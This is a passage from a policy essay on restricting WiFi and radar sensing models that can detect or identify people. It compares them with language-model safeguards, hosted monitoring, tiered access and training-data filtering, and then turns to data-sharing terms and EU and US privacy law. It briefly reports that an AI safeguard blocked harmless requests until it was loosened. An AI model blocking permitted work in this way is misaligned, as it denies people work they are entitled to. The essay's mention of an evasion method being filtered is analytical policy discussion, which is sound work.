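A model's size affects how well a restriction on it can work. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, on which the newer model builds, has 3 trillion parameters. At four bits each, these take up about 1.5 terabytes, so few people can run such a model on their own equipment. Most use it through a company, which can monitor requests. The largest network that Jiang and colleagues tested for WiFi sensing had 86 million parameters, about 35,000 times fewer. RuView offers a version of its encoder that fits in 8 KB, about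 as much as three pages of plain text, so someone could get around a restriction by emailing it.

Rules based on computing power would also miss sensing models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If UniCSI's processor had carried out a quadrillion calculations a second for all 14.75 hours, the total would be about 5 × 10¹⁹, almost 200,000 times smaller than that threshold. Such a rule would exempt a small model that could reliably recognise strangers, just as it would exempt one that turned on the lights.

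Restrictions on sensing models do less harm because each model has a narrow range of uses. Withdrawing a language model affects programmers, students and doctors at once, while withholding a model that identifies people by gait need not affect anyone who wants a fall detector. This advantage is smaller for general-purpose encoders. Jiang and colleagues' pretraining improved recognition of both activities and individuals, so publishing the encoder for one purpose would also help with the other.

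The need for proximity limits how far harm can spread. A person using BFI needs a receiver near each home, while one person with a capable hacking model can attack computers on another continent. If 1,000 people misused a published model and each watched two homes, they would reach 2,000 homes in total. An internet provider, or a criminal who had taken over many routers, could reach far more. But their main advantage is their access to the signal, and the provider at least can afford to train its own models.

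Defences against misuse spread much faster for hosted language models than for WiFi. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By 1 July, it had a new filter that blocked one method of evading its safeguards in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Every user got the filter because the model ran on Anthropic's servers. AsiaOne notes that developers of open-weight models are less able to update safeguards or monitor use after the files have spread.

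A policy of waiting until defences exist could mean waiting until a defence is published or until a large majority of homes have it. For presence detection, the first wait may already be over, since Xiao and colleagues published a promising defence against LeakyBeam in 2025. The second could delay research for a decade, because a household's protection depends on its access point and often on its other devices. If a fifth of the remaining unprotected homes got a protected access point each year, about half would still be unprotected after three years (0.8³), and protecting 90% of homes would take just over ten years.

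Internet providers could shorten that delay. Comcast added motion sensing to routers already in customers' homes, and a provider might be able to distribute a privacy defence the same way. That would protect many more people than keeping a model private.

### Anthropic's two sets of access terms

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security teams and explains that the skills needed to find and fix a software flaw also help an attacker exploit it.

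Safeguards on language models work because a user has to ask for something. In the original Claude Fable 5, Anthropic passed queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that it would catch some harmless requests. The company could also correct such errors later. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, but still blocked work such as virology and toxicology.

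A sensing model receives only numbers, so it has no request to refuse. The data from someone getting out of bed looks the same whether a nurse or a stalker recorded it. A developer could make the software require proof of consent before it runs, but anyone with the code could remove that check.

A sensing company could still copy the separate access terms if it ran the model on its own servers. It might offer motion alerts to every customer and breathing measurements only to hospitals and care companies. Vetting would work less well for private customers, because an abusive partner with a genuine account and address would pass an identity check. The company would therefore also have to get consent from everyone else in the home, who might not feel free to refuse.

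Hosting also creates a privacy risk. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, customers must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. A sensing service with the same rule would hold a month of recordings from people's bedrooms and bathrooms. Those recordings might help the company catch a customer monitoring someone else's home, but thieves could also try to steal them and courts could demand them. A model that runs on a small computer in the patient's home avoids this risk.

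The company is developing a system that runs the safety checks where the customer's data is stored. A sensor could similarly process its signal locally and send out only an alert. This would limit what the vendor learns, but it would not stop an owner from misusing the sensor.

### Moonshot's filtered training data

Moonshot used a method that can work without a server. It removed cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, including from the simulated tasks used in later training, but kept general programming. According to AsiaOne, the company aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This aim is close to a test of marginal risk, because it compares the model with what already exists.

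In the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of tasks and the published one solved 81%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. Constantin reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. The uncut version would therefore have raised the best score among these open models by about five points, while the published one did not raise it. But Kimi K3 had scored only 33.3%, so most of the hacking ability came back with general improvements despite the filter.

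Developers of sensing models could try something similar with identity by leaving names out of the training data, which would stop a model from learning to name particular people. But an encoder pretrained on unlabeled recordings can still pick up differences between individuals. Jiang and colleagues pretrained their encoder without names, and it still made later identification in a new room more accurate.

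A stronger method would adapt the technique developers use to make models ignore the room. A second network would try to guess who was in each recording, and the encoder would learn to remove the clues that network used. The developer could then publish a comparison like Moonshot's, showing how accurately a newly trained classifier could identify people from the encoder's output with and without this step, and how much accuracy the fall detector lost.

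The method could weaken fall detection slightly or seriously, because height and walking speed, which help to identify people, may also help a model recognise a fall or a decline in someone's health. Someone with enough recordings could also retrain the published encoder to recover what the developer had removed. The network is so small that this would take far less computing power than retraining Kimi. The method would therefore protect best against users who lack recordings of their own.

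### How the BFId recordings are shared

Todt and colleagues asked their volunteers separately whether other scientists could use their recordings for research, and 181 of the 197 agreed. The researchers call restricted access "an advisable compromise" between privacy and open science because of what future methods might infer from the recordings.

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *BFId Dataset Release Agreement* requires every user to sign it and receive approval. Users may use the recordings only for academic research and may not modify them or pass them on, even to another department of the same university. Students, and postdoctoral researchers without a permanent contract, also need a permanent staff member to sign. Users agree to cover any losses or claims that their work causes the institute.

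These terms make each user responsible for their copy. But the agreement contains no explicit ban on trying to identify the volunteers, no deadline for deleting the recordings and no rule about publishing models trained on them. The last omission matters most for open weights, because a model can retain information about the people in its training data. The EU's data protection authorities concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and needs to be assessed case by case.

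The restrictions protect the volunteers more than the general public. A burglar would gain almost nothing from recordings of students walking through a laboratory, since a network trained on them fails even when the antenna is moved. But a future method could use the recordings to learn about the volunteers' health, or match them to recordings of the same people walking elsewhere. Regardless of the risk, the 181 volunteers agreed to sharing with scientists, so posting their recordings publicly would go beyond their consent.

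Restricted access preserves much of the scientific value, but an outsider may not be able to repeat the main experiment exactly. That experiment used 161 people with working BFI recordings. KIT's access request page, *BFId Dataset*, describes recordings of 197 people but doesn't give the number in the shared copy. If the 16 people who declined to share their recordings were spread evenly among the 197, about 148 of the 161 would be available. This slightly smaller group should give nearly the same accuracy.

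The limits on who may use the recordings, and how, are more serious for research on defences. Router manufacturers are the most likely to deploy a defence, but the terms exclude commercial work. The ban on modification, taken literally, could also prevent a useful test. Xiao and colleagues' scramble multiplies each feedback matrix by a random one, so a researcher could apply it to a copy of the existing BFId reports and check whether it prevents identification, without recording anyone again. But this would alter the copy. The rule is probably meant to stop people from circulating changed versions, and an added sentence could allow temporary changes for analysis.

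KIT could also run tests for others. A manufacturer would submit a defence, and KIT would apply it to the recordings on its own computers and return only the accuracy. This would be a more useful equivalent of a hosted language model than a hosted sensor would be, because the people who need protection are those in the recordings. KIT would have to check whether the volunteers' consent covers tests for a company.

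Releasing code seems worth the risk because other researchers need it to find errors. BFId uses a standard type of network that a competent programmer could build from the paper, so keeping code like this secret would hinder researchers checking the work more than it would hinder attackers.

### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, counts data about a person's behavioural characteristics, as well as their appearance, as biometric if technical processing allows or confirms their unique identification. Article 9 forbids using such data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The information sheet for Todt and colleagues' study stated that volunteers' recordings would include biometric data of this kind.

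A company could dispute whether its own WiFi recordings meet this definition. BFId identified people almost perfectly in recordings from one visit but did little better than guessing on another. The company might argue that its recordings did not allow identification, even if a better model could later identify people from them. Ordinary data protection rules could still apply, because they cover people whom a company can single out without knowing their names. This fits Todt and colleagues' concern that two walks by the same stranger could be linked.

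A system can detect that someone is present without identifying them. A record of movement in a particular flat is still personal data if the company knows who lives there. Article 9 of the GDPR, which gives sensitive data stricter protection, does not normally cover such a record, but the company needs a legal basis for collecting it and has to tell people about it. Article 9 may cover breathing measurements if they reveal something about a person's health.

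The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities. In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a home security camera that also filmed the street fell outside this exemption. By the same reasoning, someone who used WiFi to monitor the flat next door could hardly rely on the exemption. An abusive partner monitoring their own home would have a better claim to it, and the victim would probably have to turn to laws on stalking or domestic abuse.

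The AI Act adds rules for systems that compare people's biometric data with a database. Its introduction lists gait, body shape and heart rate among the features such systems can use, so the rules can cover sensing by WiFi and radar. Since February 2025, the Act has banned police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public places, with exceptions such as searching for abducted people or preventing an imminent attack. Police in the EU would normally break this ban if they recreated the protest example by waiting for particular people to pass a café.

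Other remote identification counts as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight, but those duties have not started. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June that the EU's governments had approved changes to the Act. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that these changes postponed the deadline for such systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing the duties. Transparency rules that took effect on 2 August 2026 require an organisation to tell people if it uses a system to categorise them by their biometric data, which could apply to a radar that estimates sex.

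The EU AI Act partly supports leaving open models unrestricted. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless someone markets or uses them as high-risk systems, or the Act's bans or transparency rules apply. Much depends on the developer's stated purpose. Publishing free weights for detecting falls would bring few duties under the Act, but offering the same weights for recognising passers-by could bring many. A licence that forbids commercial use, like the one on RuView's best pose model, may not count as free and open-source.

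However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview last updated in October 2026, explains that the law also regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities, so use is not its only criterion. The law places no duties on people who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A stalker would therefore probably not break the Act's rules for users, but would break other laws.

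### American law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house from across the street to look for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search and presumptively required a warrant. The rule covers technology "not in general public use" that reveals details of a home which police could otherwise learn only by entering. The majority wanted it to apply to more advanced devices too, and mentioned research on radars that could detect people through walls.

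In *United States v. Denson* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a case in which officers used a handheld radar to detect whether anyone was inside a house before they entered to arrest a man. The judges wrote that using the radar without a warrant raised "grave Fourth Amendment questions", but they upheld the entry because the officers had other reasons to believe the man was home.

The phrase "general public use" in *Kyllo* creates a problem for open release. WiFi cards are already in most homes, and if millions of people have downloaded sensing software, police could argue that it is in general use too. Justice Stevens objected in his *Kyllo* dissent that this condition would weaken privacy as intrusive equipment became more common. A court could avoid this by considering how often people actually use WiFi to look into other people's homes rather than how many own the hardware,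 since *Kyllo* does not settle which measure applies.

Police might also get motion records from an internet provider instead of measuring the signal themselves. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court generally required a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location, even though the phone company held them. The decision was narrow and did not address motion records from a router. Those records reveal less about a person's travels than phone location records do, but more about what happens inside the home, which the court has traditionally protected most.

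The Fourth Amendment applies only to the government, so it does not restrain a neighbour. The federal Wiretap Act also covers private individuals. In *Joffe v. Google* (2013), an appeals court held that the Act could protect data sent over unencrypted home WiFi networks, after Google's Street View cars had recorded emails and passwords. It is less clear whether a beamforming report, which describes only the radio channel, counts as the contents of a communication.

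State biometric laws differ on whether they cover gait:

| State law | Does it cover gait? | Who it restricts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) | Not listed; covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face | Private organisations and individuals |
| Texas biometric law (2009) | Not listed; covers a similar set | People who collect the data for a commercial purpose |
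| California Consumer Privacy Act (2018) | Yes, if the pattern contains identifying information | Larger businesses and those that trade in data |
| Washington My Health My Data Act (2023) | Yes, if the pattern contains identifying information | Businesses that handle consumers' health data |

Illinois's biometric privacy law is known for strict enforcement because individuals can sue under it, but its list of biometric identifiers was written with older technology in mind. A company that recognised customers by their effect on WiFi signals could probably argue that it had not scanned their hands or faces. California's privacy law also protects information linked to a household, so it can cover a record of motion that names nobody.

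### Enforcement against companies and individuals

Laws on use are easier to enforce against companies. A company has to advertise its product, and regulators can demand its records and examine its software. It can also afford to develop its own models, so keeping research weights private would not stop it. Laws on use therefore protect people from mass surveillance by companies better than restrictions on release do.

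Fines would do little to deter a neighbour who only listens, because passive collection leaves so little evidence. If one listener in 10,000 were caught, the expected cost of a €100,000 fine would be €10 per listener. Withholding models would not help much either, because the neighbour can detect presence without one. Making routers scramble their feedback by default would protect the household even if nobody discovered the listener.
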